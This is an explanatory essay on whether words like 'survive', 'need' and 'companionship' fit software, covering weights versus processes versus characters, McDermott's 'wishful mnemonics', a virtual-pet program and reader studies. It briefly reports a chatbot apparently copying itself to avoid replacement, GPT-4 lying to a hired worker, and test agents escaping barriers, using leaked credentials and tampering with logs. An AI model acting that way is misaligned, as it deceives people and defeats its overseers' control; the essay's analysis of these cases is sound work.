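# Biological concepts and computer programs: whether software can survive, need or behave

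## Programs, running processes and organisms

In a July 2025 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that chatbots "want to survive like we do." He was describing a test in which a chatbot, facing replacement, appeared to copy itself to another server. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* quotes and disputes the remark. Like Hinton, people often describe AI systems in words they first learned to use for living things, saying that the systems want to survive, need resources or keep each other company.

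Critics of the habit reply that these words belong to organisms and lead to false conclusions about software. Some go further and hold that a program only rearranges symbols and does nothing of its own accord. Others, including Hinton, think software can come to protect its own existence whether or not anyone would call it alive. The dispute draws on biology, the philosophy of mind and software engineering, and much of it goes wrong because the words used for the software don't identify an object that an engineer could point to. Hinton's phrases all have this problem. In the same lecture, Hinton spoke of "this thing" that does not want anyone to shut it down. Hinton referred to "any sufficiently intelligent agent" when answering Quanta Magazine, and to non-biological things that are "other beings like us" in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. By September 2026, Hinton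 was using the plural again, as Ma reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026): "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

### What "they" could refer to

These chatbots run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function loosely inspired by brain cells, that developers train to continue text. Given the opening of a news article or a piece of computer code, it produces a likely next word, then the next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers such as Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, turn a language model into an assistant. The developers give it dialogues between a user and a character named "the Assistant", and adjust it until the Assistant's lines are helpful and accurate. When a customer types a question, the software inserts it as the user's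 line and the model continues the dialogue.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that deep learning models learn their tasks from data rather than from hand-written instructions. The word "program" normally means written instructions, but for a chatbot it also includes a very large file of weights that nobody wrote line by line, alongside the ordinary code that carries out the arithmetic.

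"They" could mean that file, which can sit on a disk for years without being run. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, on January 5, 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process. This process leaves the file intact. Strictly speaking, the file is a copy of the abstract function that the weights define, much as a printed score is a copy of a symphony. The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that anyone talks to the abstract function. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons: an abstract function need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it produces behaviour so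 different across settings that no single description fits it.

A running process is a program that a physical machine is executing at a particular time, so it has a beginning and an end. Rapaport, in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, distinguishes a procedure, which is a set of statements or steps, from an executor, which is the human or computer that carries them out. The process is easy to find for a word processor on a laptop but harder to find for a chatbot, because the company may send each message in a conversation to different hardware. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who imagines one step of a conversation taking place in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Birch concludes that only a textual record persists through the conversation, and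 that the companion on the other end is an illusion.

Other philosophers think that something does persist. They call it a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on a single conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it with the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which a customer can fill and empty even though many computers around the world jointly maintain it. Sometimes the service switches to another model partway through a conversation, for instance to a slower one for a hard question. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties our interlocutor to the thread of the conversation, so it survives the switch. Beckmann and Butlin think it does not, because of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier words into its work on the current one. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current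 standards, the prediction at the 101st token (a word or part of a word) draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions: 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions. Each link carries a signal of 128 numbers. Together they carry far more than a transcript holds, which is evidence against Birch's claim that only text connects one step to the next. This does not settle whether there is a single lasting individual, and Beckmann and Butlin also take two rival views seriously.

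"They" could also mean the hardware. The chips in a data centre draw current, give off heat and eventually fail, so they resemble bodies a little more than a file does. But chips and chatbots don't correspond one to one. A conversation can use several machines, a chip can serve many conversations at once, and engineers can withdraw a chatbot while keeping every chip running with another model.

That leaves the character that "I" refers to in the chatbot's sentences. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character, the Assistant, from the model that generates its lines, as one distinguishes a person in a novel from the novelist. They think it sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the character but risky to attribute them to the model. In one of their examples, a Claude model managing a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order by hand and described the blazer and tie it was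 wearing. That description could fit a character, but not a file, process or chip.

Researchers disagree about how real such characters are. Birch regards them as projections by the user. Keeling and Street defend the view that a character exists in the exchange between user and model, has beliefs and desires, and can continue even when several models take turns producing its words. The character is also separable from the other three candidates, which matters when discussing survival. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, points out that readers can recognise a reply as typical of Claude without knowing which model, process or conversation produced it, and that a human parodist can write in the same manner. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) adds that two systems may have the same "functional self" and still be two separate candidates for moral concern.

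Other divisions are possible. Loi reports a scheme by Douglas and colleagues with six candidates, including the whole lineage of successive models and the character together with its surrounding tools. But four are enough to show how much Hinton's sentence leaves unspecified. If a chatbot did copy itself to another server, the weights would be preserved and the old machine left behind. The old process would not carry over, so anyone who wanted to use the copy would have to start a new one. The copy might then produce the same character or a different one, depending on the text the operator gave it. "It survived" would therefore be true of the weights, false of the process, irrelevant to the machine and uncertain for the character.

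### Symbols, meanings and tools

A second set of terms concerns what programs work on. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for rearranging them, apart from what they mean. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. For example, applying the rule "delete the cross and close the gap" to the string "||| + ||||" gives "|||||||". The rule refers only to shapes and positions, so a person could follow it without having heard of numbers. The result gives the size of two flocks together if each stroke stands for a sheep, or the length of a train if each stands for a railway carriage. The rule works equally well in both cases and does not determine which reading is right.

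The strokes stand for sheep because a shepherd uses them that way. Philosophers call this derived meaning, which symbols have only because a user or maker gives it to them. Road signs and the numbers on a petrol gauge have it too. A shepherd's own thought about the sheep does not seem to depend in the same way on someone else interpreting it, and much of the argument over AI is about whether any state of a computer could have meaning in the way that the shepherd's thought does.

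Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a chatbot's sentences lack even literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models cannot plausibly have. Rapaport, by contrast, holds that computers interpret signs, as people do, and that AI computers could in principle have minds.

Symbols can also have effects, as AI agents show. An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that developers connect to tools and run in a loop. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines it similarly: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." If a programmer asks an agent to repair a faulty website, the model produces text that names a command, such as one to open a file. The surrounding software, often called the harness, carries out the command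 and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another command, and the loop continues until the harness reaches a stopping condition. The model produces only text, but the commands that the harness carries out change the website.

Writers describe this arrangement differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative models because agents "can act, with direct effects on their environment". Willison, who builds software with these tools, says that humans form their own goals and answer for what they do, and denies that AI agents can do either, "despite the name". The two descriptions conflict if acting requires goals of one's own, but not if it only means having effects.

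### Three claims that people run together

The debate over describing machines in biological and mental terms is much older than chatbots. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener and others founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and described both in the same terms of goals and signals. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled nerve cells as logical switches in 1943. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Strong objections came in the 1970s and 1980s. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the ambitions of AI research, and in 1980 John Searle published the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who follows rules for Chinese symbols without understanding them. In the same period the biologists Humberto Maturana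 and Francisco Varela proposed defining a living thing by autopoiesis, its continual production of its own parts and boundary. Around 1990 researchers in artificial life wrote self-copying programs that competed for computer memory and processor time, and some of them were willing to call the programs alive. Language models have brought these arguments to a far larger public because their output is in everyday language and often in the first person.

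Out of this history come three claims that tend to travel as a package:

- Biological words such as "survive", "need" and "companionship" mislead people when they apply them to software.
- Programs are purely syntactic and do not behave. Things happen in a computer, but nothing there does anything.
- The existing vocabulary is inadequate, and artificial systems call for a new one.

A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the others without contradiction. Someone who watches a chess program win a tournament may say that it clearly behaves, because it picks moves and the moves beat people, yet think it absurd to say that the program is hungry for victory or afraid of losing. This person accepts the claim about biological words but rejects the claim about syntax. Conversely, someone convinced that programs are nothing but syntax may see no harm in "computer virus" or "starved of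 memory", because engineers use such phrases every day and draw no false conclusions from them.

The demand for new words is separate from the claims that biological words mislead and that programs do not behave. Someone who accepts both claims may still find plain English sufficient, and write "requires" for "needs" and "keeps running" for "survives". Someone who rejects both may want better terms just to be more precise. Before settling on a definition of "agent", Willison gathered 211 definitions from readers and had a language model sort them, which produced 13 groups. Willison's complaint was that people were using one word for entirely different things, and it would be valid whatever is true of organisms or syntax.

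The claim about syntax also has two parts, one about what programs are and one about what they do. A person could accept that a program contains only rules for rearranging symbols and still hold that a machine behaves when it runs one. A file on an idle disk does nothing. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, attributed the behavior to the machine when they wrote, in a passage that Rapaport quotes, that the result of loading a program is "a machine that behaves in the way prescribed by the program".

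## How the words food, companionship and survival mislead when applied to software

An early complaint about borrowed words came from inside AI research. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked programmers' habit of giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott called these "wishful mnemonics", meaning easily remembered names that describe what the programmer hopes the code will do. In a passage quoted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did part of the work of understanding.

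*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, gives another of McDermott's examples. Some programs of the time recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking a label HAPPINESS to a label STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is changed to G1073, the link "looks much more dubious", because the labels only ever got their meaning from the English words. According to Ireson-Paine, who summarised McDermott's paper 33 years later, McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes.

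A programmer or reporter notices that software resembles something familiar and borrows its name. Readers then assume the software shares other traits with whatever usually has that name, and they expect it to do things for which the name is the only evidence. The philosopher John Wilkins illustrates this mistake in *Do bacteria think?* (Evolving Thoughts, 2007). Suppose someone sees ants doing something that resembles baseball and calls it "ant baseball". The name does no harm until someone else uses the rules of human baseball to predict what the ants will do next.

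### Renaming the parts of a virtual pet

A virtual pet is a toy program that a player looks after. This one takes ten lines of Python, a common programming language:

```
hunger = 0
friend = 0
alive = True
while alive:
    key = input()
    hunger = hunger + 1
    if key == "f": hunger = 0
    if key == "v": friend = friend + 1
    if hunger > 9: alive = False
print("Your pet has died.")
```

The program waits for the player to type something and press Enter. Each entry raises `hunger` by one. Typing "f" feeds the pet and sets `hunger` back to zero, and typing "v" visits it. After ten entries in a row without an "f", the loop ends and the program prints the sad message.

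A programmer applying McDermott's remedy would rename `hunger`, `friend` and `alive` as x, y and z, and change the message to "Stopped." The computer would carry out the same steps, but fewer conclusions about the program would look reasonable.

| Conclusion a reader might draw from the names | Does the renamed program support it? |
|---|---|
| Feeding keeps the pet going | Yes. Typing "f" sets x to 0, and the loop stops only when x passes 9 |
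| The pet will die if nobody feeds it for a week | No. x rises only when somebody types, so a week of silence changes nothing |
| Visits make the pet less lonely | No. y counts the visits, but nothing else in the program depends on y |
| The pet feels worse as hunger rises | No. x is 8 instead of 2, and nothing else differs |
| Death is final | No. Anyone can run the program again, starting from x = 0 |

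Two of the failed conclusions are false predictions about what the program will do, and anyone could check them by leaving the program alone for a week or running it twice. The renamed code would work equally well as a service reminder on a photocopier, with x counting the copies since the last service and y counting the colour ones.

Renaming something removes only the support that a claim about it drew from the name. A physiologist could relabel ghrelin, a hormone that stimulates appetite, as G0034, and a rat injected with it would still eat more. The evidence that ghrelin is involved in hunger comes from its effects on the rat, which don't depend on the label. Finding out whether a claim has any other support requires examining the mechanism.

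Language models complicate matters because their weights are billions of numbers that no programmer named. The suggestive words come from people who describe the model and from the model's own output. Quanta Magazine traces one such description. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had failed to solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites. He said it then went to Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and lied to a worker about having a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track of the task.

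Harari's story misleads because it omits the instructions the model was given. Changing the verbs would not have fixed this, since "asked" and "hired" are fair enough descriptions of the exchange, and the model did make up the vision impairment. When listeners hear that somebody lied to a worker they had hired, and hear nothing about orders, they assume a motive, because a person who did that would have had one.

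### Food

Food gives an animal energy and the material to build and repair its body. When food runs short, hunger drives the animal to look for more.

Food gives an organism energy and the material to repair itself and grow, but electricity gives a computer only energy. It can't mend a cracked chip or grow a new one. An ordinary server also has nothing like hunger. A laptop's low-battery warning is a little closer because it responds to a shortage, but the warning is meant for the owner, and a laptop that runs flat works normally once someone plugs it in. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini argues that organisms use energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, while current AI systems pursue only goals that someone else has assigned. Hossaini thinks future digital systems with the agency of organisms are a more plausible threat than runaway intelligence.

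People also describe computing time as food for software, and engineers use "starvation" as a technical term. A process starves when it never gets a turn on the processor because other processes keep going first. It stays in memory unchanged, and if it finally gets a turn, after a second or a month, it continues with the next instruction. The biological meaning of the word misleads because it suggests that the process weakens, as a starving animal does. The animal burns its own tissue, and after a certain point feeding it no longer helps.

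Computing time also differs from food because extra computing time often lets a language model work through more steps and give a better answer, while extra food does not help a well-fed person solve problems. In this respect, computing time is more like working hours.

The conclusion that software does not run without electricity passes the renaming test. A car, similarly, does not run for long without oil. People who plan power grids need to know that software depends on electricity, and "power-hungry chips" is a harmless way of putting it. But it does not follow that software will seek out electricity as a hungry animal seeks out food. Hunger explains why the animal does so. If software did the same, the explanation would have to be different, such as a goal that takes a lot of computing to reach. When people now speak of AI's appetite for power, it is companies that order the chips and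 sign the electricity contracts.

### Companionship

Social animals need company partly to stay alive. A young monkey gets milk, warmth and protection from its mother. Isolation is also harmful in itself. In the 1960s the psychologist Harry Harlow raised rhesus monkeys alone, with enough to eat, and they grew up severely disturbed.

Programs exchange messages, but they do not depend on each other as Harlow's monkeys depended on companionship. If an online shop's software requests a price from a database and gets no answer, it typically waits for a fixed number of seconds and then reports an error. The missing answer delays a task, and an engineer can fix the problem, with no loss, by connecting the shop to another database that holds the same prices. Supplying the monkeys with information could not have made up for a lack of companionship.

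On an ordinary chat service, the model computes a reply and then does no more work on that conversation until the next message arrives. If the chatbot expresses loneliness by writing "I missed you while you were away", it is describing a period when nothing was running for that user. Unless the surrounding software adds the date to the model's input, the model receives the same text whether the user returns after a minute or a year.

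Manufacturers have nonetheless made products seem lonely for decades. The Tamagotchi, a virtual pet on a keyring that Bandai released in Japan in 1996, beeped when it was time for its owner to attend to it. The developer of a companion app could write a rule that sends "It's so quiet without you" to any customer who has not logged in for two days. The customer may conclude that staying away hurts someone. Described in neutral terms, the rule makes the server send message M17 after 48 hours without a login. From that description, the customer could conclude only that the company would like them to come back.

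This argument is about evidence, so it does not rule out that a chatbot character could want company. Keeling and Street, who think such characters have beliefs and desires, could hold that one of them wants company. But they would need better evidence than a sentence that a developer scheduled in advance, or that a model produced because people in its training data wrote similar things to each other.

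### Survival

When an animal dies, its body stops maintaining itself, it does nothing further, whatever it had learned is lost, and nobody can reverse any of this. Because these things happen together, people can use one word for all of them. Ordinary software maintenance can cause some of them without the others. The table tracks the four things that "chatbot" could refer to when people say that a chatbot survived.

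| What the operator does | Weights | Process | Hardware | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses the process and resumes it | Unchanged | Continues from where it stopped | Unchanged | Continues in mid-sentence |
| Ends the process and starts another | Unchanged | The old one is over | Unchanged | Continues if the software supplies the earlier text |
| Copies the weights to a second server | Now in two places | No new one until someone starts it | Unchanged | Can appear in two places at once |
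| Restores an agent from last week's backup | Usually the same as before | A new one starts | Any suitable machine will do | Returns without the past week's notes |
| Deletes every stored copy of the weights | Gone from disk | Can run on from memory, but nobody can restart it | Unchanged | Another model might imitate it |

No row matches the death of an animal in every column. Engineers use a command called "kill" to end processes many times a day, and they feel no loss because they can start another. Deleting the weights comes closest to death, but only if every copy is deleted. An operator who made a copy yesterday loses almost nothing by deleting the original today. Restoring a backup resembles amnesia more than death or rescue, because the agent continues without a stretch of its past, such as a week.

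The word "survive" misleads most when software is copied. If two servers hold the same weights and run the same conversation, and the operator shuts one down, an observer could say that one of two individuals died or that a single individual lost a spare part. Both descriptions fit the same facts about the servers. *Darwin in the machine* (Nugen, 2025) examines how evolutionary language in AI research encourages people to picture AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals, sometimes even as a new species. "Survive" encourages that picture here because the verb takes a subject, and readers assume that there is exactly one.

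Some organisms can also be copied or paused. When a bacterium divides, it leaves two cells and no corpse. Tardigrades, animals about a millimetre long or less, can dry out until their metabolism nearly stops, then revive in water. Microbiologists freeze samples of a bacterial strain and thaw them years later, which is close to restoring a backup. The word "survival" is clearest for creatures with one body and no copies, such as humans, and readers reason from their own case. Copying and pausing make the word less clear for software, but they don't rule it out altogether.

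According to Quanta Magazine, Harari told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that evolution had shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate", and then that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". Listeners are left to conclude that AI agents will lie and manipulate as animals do. The first premise, even if true, is about creatures whose ancestors competed to leave offspring. It applies to AI agents only if their "will to survive" arose or works in a similar way, and using the word "survive" for both does not establish that.

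Even in neutral terms, a process will not finish its job if an operator stops it first. An agent that models its own situation might take this into account, and Hinton's argument that AI systems will try to keep themselves running starts from there. That argument is about goals and does not depend on the word "survive". It also leaves open which of the four candidates the agent would protect. For many jobs, a replacement with the same instructions would do.

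### Experiments on readers

Critics of these words generally assume that the words change what readers believe. Researchers who have tested this have mostly failed to find the effect.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test, with 954 people, of whether human-like descriptions affect trust in a product. The researchers invented eight pairs of competing products, such as two personal assistants or two kinds of drone, and wrote two descriptions of each product in fewer than 80 words, one with human-like language and one without. Participants saw a human-like description of one product beside a plain description of its rival and chose the product they would trust more. In 4,985 choices about what they would trust for their own use, participants chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is close enough to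 half to be chance.

The type of product seemed to matter more. Participants leaned towards the human-like descriptions of recommender systems and personal assistants, and did so again in a second round, when the researchers described those products with a different category of human-like wording. Biological metaphors, one of the categories, made no significant difference in either round, but these were words such as "neurons" and "synapses", which have little to do with hunger or death. Participants also had to choose one product, and many wrote that they distrusted both and had picked the less bad one.

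*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs rather than choices between products. Between January and May 2026, the researchers surveyed people in the United States, gave them seven or eight pages of articles to read, and surveyed them again. Excluding those who failed a reading test left 815 participants. The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, and came in a human-like and a plain version with the same content. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The survey questions covered responsibility for harm, human loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

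The combined results favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. A fifth group showed that the method could detect a change. Its 97 members read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety tests. For safety tests, the data were about 37 times as probable if opinions had shifted as if they had not.

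The result is less clear for language models, the topic that matters most here. Among people who read about them, the answers on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive. The researchers found evidence against an effect only among people who read about recommendation systems, or when they pooled the two groups. Hou and colleagues also tested only a single sitting, and they say years of exposure might have an effect that an hour of reading does not. They cite a 2025 experiment by Dorsch and Deroy on AI for cars, in which the labels "trustworthy" and "reliable" likewise made no overall difference to people's judgments.

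More basically, the researchers changed the style of a text while keeping its content, so these experiments don't show that words like "survive" are harmless. "The chatbot wanted to survive" differs in content from "the model produced a command that copied a file", because it adds a claim about why the model did so. In that respect it is closer to the articles about catastrophe, which changed minds, than to the edited explainers, which didn't. Nobody in either study read that software was hungry, lonely or afraid of dying. Both studies also recruited members of the public through an online platform, whereas McDermott worried about researchers fooling themselves.

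Changing the machine itself has had clearer effects. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on AI translation, reviews some of this work. Waytz and colleagues gave a self-driving vehicle human-like features and found that people trusted it more. Natarajan and Gombolay found that how human-like a robot seemed was among the strongest predictors of whether people trusted and obeyed it. On this evidence, a companion app is more likely to mislead its users by sending lonely messages than a journalist is by writing that the app is lonely.

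### Borrowed words in biology

Biologists borrow words as freely as programmers do, saying that enzymes "proofread" DNA and that genes are "selfish". If those words are acceptable for molecules, objecting to "survive" for software may seem fussy.

Wilkins, who came up with ant baseball, would stop using such words in biology too. Wilkins wrote that genes do not get proofread and that molecules alter mismatched stretches of DNA until they match. In 2006 Wilkins asked the bacteriologist James Shapiro what would be lost by describing bacteria without words like "knowledge" and "problem". Shapiro thought a great deal would be lost, while Wilkins thought nothing would. A reader of Evolving Thoughts then made a good case for "proofreading". When DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA, adds a wrong building block, it stalls briefly, cuts the block out and carries on. Someone with no time to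 study the chemistry can correctly infer from that one word that the enzyme stops, erases and continues.

Describing an enzyme as "proofreading" works because people draw the right conclusions from it. Hardly anyone infers that the enzyme can read. "Computer virus" also works, because people expect it to copy itself and spread from machine to machine, and it does. "Selfish gene" has caused more confusion. Richard Dawkins used it to explain mathematical results about which genes spread, but some readers took it as a claim about what genes care about. According to Wilkins, the philosopher Mary Midgley was one of them. The same word can also be clear in one sentence and misleading in another. When an engineer says that a setting "survives a restart", everyone understands that it will still be there afterwards. But "the chatbot wants to survive" leads people to expect fear, cunning and a single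 self to protect.

Avoiding metaphor is hard, even for people who try. The science writer Philip Ball criticised many of biology's standard metaphors in *How Life Works*, and Making Science Public's *A new language for a new biology?* (2024) records the blogger's alarm at the prospect of losing them. *Metaphors in AI and genomics* (2026), on the same blog, describes how the blogger, when asked what a language model was, thought of a machine that extrudes text. Another such metaphor is "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender, among the best-known critics of human-like language about AI, coined with colleagues in 2021 to deny that language models understand anything. The phrase compares the software to a sociable bird that suffers when its owner neglects it, but few people have concluded from it that language models suffer in this way.

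### The press dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". Around the same time, news spread of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents in a test run had got past the barriers around them, used leaked credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers and tampered with logs.

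Several writers responded by criticizing the language of the debate. Olson (2026), a technology columnist, argued in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that loose wording hides human failures, and admitted to a share of the blame. Olson objected even to calling AI companies "labs", because the word makes businesses sound like scientific institutions. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, went further, arguing that the vocabulary of AI distorts public understanding and derails law and policy. President Trump had just urged the United Nations to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", another example of what McDermott called a wishful mnemonic.

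Sinha's best example is "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements. A person who hallucinates has temporarily stopped perceiving the world correctly, as they normally do. A language model predicts likely text in the same way whether the result is true or false. Readers who take the word seriously will therefore expect errors to be lapses in otherwise reliable output, and may trust the rest too much. The broader claim about policy is harder to support. Sinha gives reasons why the words could mislead, but Hou and colleagues had looked for a related effect on readers that spring and found little sign of one.

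In an October essay in *Prospect*, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the right answer to Coxon and Hubinger is to challenge the framing rather than dispute probabilities. Ball says the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and that journalists have assumed the people who build the technology must know best. This is a fair criticism of the coverage but an incomplete reply to Hubinger, because a story can serve the interests of the people who tell it and still be true. Hubinger's estimate could be far too high, but showing that would take an argument about what AI systems can do.

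The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the Hugging Face incident as the rise and fall of "agent civilizations", with agents that were "giddy with excitement" and "sacrificed themselves". The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to the humanising language, and Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agreed and asked for something closer to an air-crash report. "Sacrificed themselves" suggests that the agents gave up something they valued for the sake of companions. A crash report would record which processes stopped, when, and what the others did next, so readers would have no grounds for inferring loyalty or courage. It would still include the facts that software had used leaked credentials to enter another company's servers and had altered the logs.

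## Why organisms have needs and whether a machine could

Anything with a job has conditional needs, which are the things it requires to do that job. A car needs oil to run, and a server needs about 140 gigabytes of memory to run Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight. If the car runs out of oil, the engine seizes and the owner can't drive it. A bacterium without sugar eventually stops existing, and many biologists and philosophers think this is bad for the bacterium itself, whether or not anyone had a use for it. In their view, the bacterium has a need of its own. The strongest case against saying that AI systems want to survive rests on an explanation of where such needs come from.

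### How a cell keeps itself going

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes a single free-living cell whose metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. A new protein is a loose chain that has to fold into a particular shape before it can work, and fats have to assemble into a membrane. Both happen properly only if the chemical conditions inside the cell stay within narrow limits. The membrane maintains those conditions with the help of embedded proteins that let nutrients in and waste out. Metabolism produces the membrane and its proteins, so the process is circular.

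If a cell stops rebuilding itself, it falls apart. Its proteins break down without being replaced, its membrane leaks, and its internal chemistry becomes more like that of the water outside. Adding sugar does not restart most dead cells, because the proteins that process sugar also needed rebuilding.

Jaeger and others call this arrangement organisational closure. A living system contains many constraints, which are structures such as enzymes and membranes that channel chemical processes in one direction rather than another. The system is closed in this sense when each constraint depends on others in the system to produce it and helps to produce at least one other. Despite the name, a cell with organisational closure needs a constant supply of matter and energy from outside.

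A candle flame helps to keep itself burning, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't make wax or a wick. Jaeger puts flames, eddies and hurricanes in a wider class of systems that last as long as energy flows through them, and says that organisms go further by using the energy to build the structures that direct it. Hossaini draws a similar line between bacteria and viruses. A virus carries genetic information but can't process energy, so it is inert outside a host cell. A file of weights on a disk is more like a virus than a bacterium, because it stores information but can't process energy.

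### How things become good or bad for a cell

Maturana and Varela, who coined the word autopoiesis for this self-production, did not at first think it gave organisms purposes. In their early work they called living things "autopoietic machines" and held that purposes belong to an observer's description of them. To say that a cell makes itself, and that it can stop, does not imply that stopping is bad.

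In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an organism has a stake in what it does because, unlike a stone, it cannot go on existing by doing nothing. He compared an organism with an engine. Fuel passes through an engine and leaves it as it was, whereas food becomes part of the animal that eats it. The matter in an animal's body is always changing, and the animal survives only by keeping up this exchange. Jonas used this argument against cybernetics. Wiener and two colleagues had called a homing torpedo purposeful because it corrects its course by feedback. Jonas answered that feedback gives the torpedo a way to reach its target but no interest in reaching it.

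Varela came to accept a similar view late in life, in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in this view. Self-production is all or nothing, because a cell is either producing itself or dead. If self-production were all that mattered, a sugar shortage that the cell survived would not be bad for it. Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, adaptivity, the ability to register a drift towards the limits of survival and counter it. A bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of sugar has this ability. On this account, a falling sugar level is worse for the bacterium than a steady one, because it brings the bacterium closer to breakdown and the bacterium acts to counter it.

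Also in 2005, according to Quanta Magazine, Di Paolo noticed a tension within autopoiesis. A cell has to be open to its surroundings to get the materials it needs to produce itself, but it also has to close itself off to remain distinct from them. It would starve if it let nothing through and dissolve if it let everything through. Because its surroundings and its own condition both change, the cell has to keep adjusting what its membrane admits. In doing so, it treats some things outside as helpful and others as harmful. Di Paolo and others who take this approach, which they call enactive, think that all caring grows out of this sorting.

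A sceptic can accept all the biology here and still object to the word "bad". A flame goes out without oxygen, but hardly anyone thinks that is bad for the flame. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi describes sentientists, philosophers who hold that only beings capable of suffering and enjoyment have interests. For them, "watering is good for the tree" is a figure of speech or a projection of our own interests. If they are right, a cell has no needs, and whether software has needs depends on whether it feels anything. Jaeger's view requires them to be wrong, because it holds that the agency of organisms requires neither thought nor intention and extends down to bacteria.

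The biology is much better established than the inference from "this would end the cell" to "this would be bad for the cell". Jonas's argument for that inference is attractive, but a sentientist need not accept it. Part of the critique of AI language holds whether or not the inference does. We can ask what a system's activity does to keep it in existence without using the word "bad", and the answers for a cell and a chatbot are very different.

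### A language model on a server

Quanta Magazine applies the account to chatbots by describing a hypothetical one with organisational closure. Its output would build and maintain the underlying model, which would otherwise fall apart, and the wrong words would damage the model. With a real chatbot, according to the magazine, "what it says has no bearing on what it is." This claim can be checked for each of the four things that "chatbot" might refer to.

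| Candidate | What keeps it in existence | What the model's output adds in an ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Disks and the operator's backups | Nothing. The file is the same after a billion replies |
| Process | Electricity, the operating system and the operator's decision to leave it running | Nothing |
| Hardware | Cooling, spare parts and technicians | Nothing, apart from some heat |
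| Character | The weights, plus the text that the software supplies | Each reply joins the text that shapes the next one |

The character is the exception, because what it says affects whether it continues. If the model produces a few replies out of character, later replies may continue in the same way, and the old character may not come back. But the character is not precarious in the way a cell is, because nothing decays when the output stops.

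A running process contributes nothing to its own upkeep, although it looks more fragile than a file and is, in a sense, always decaying and under repair. Standard memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory circuitry has to rewrite every bit, typically every 64 milliseconds. The circuitry does this whatever the program is doing, even if it is stuck in a pointless loop.

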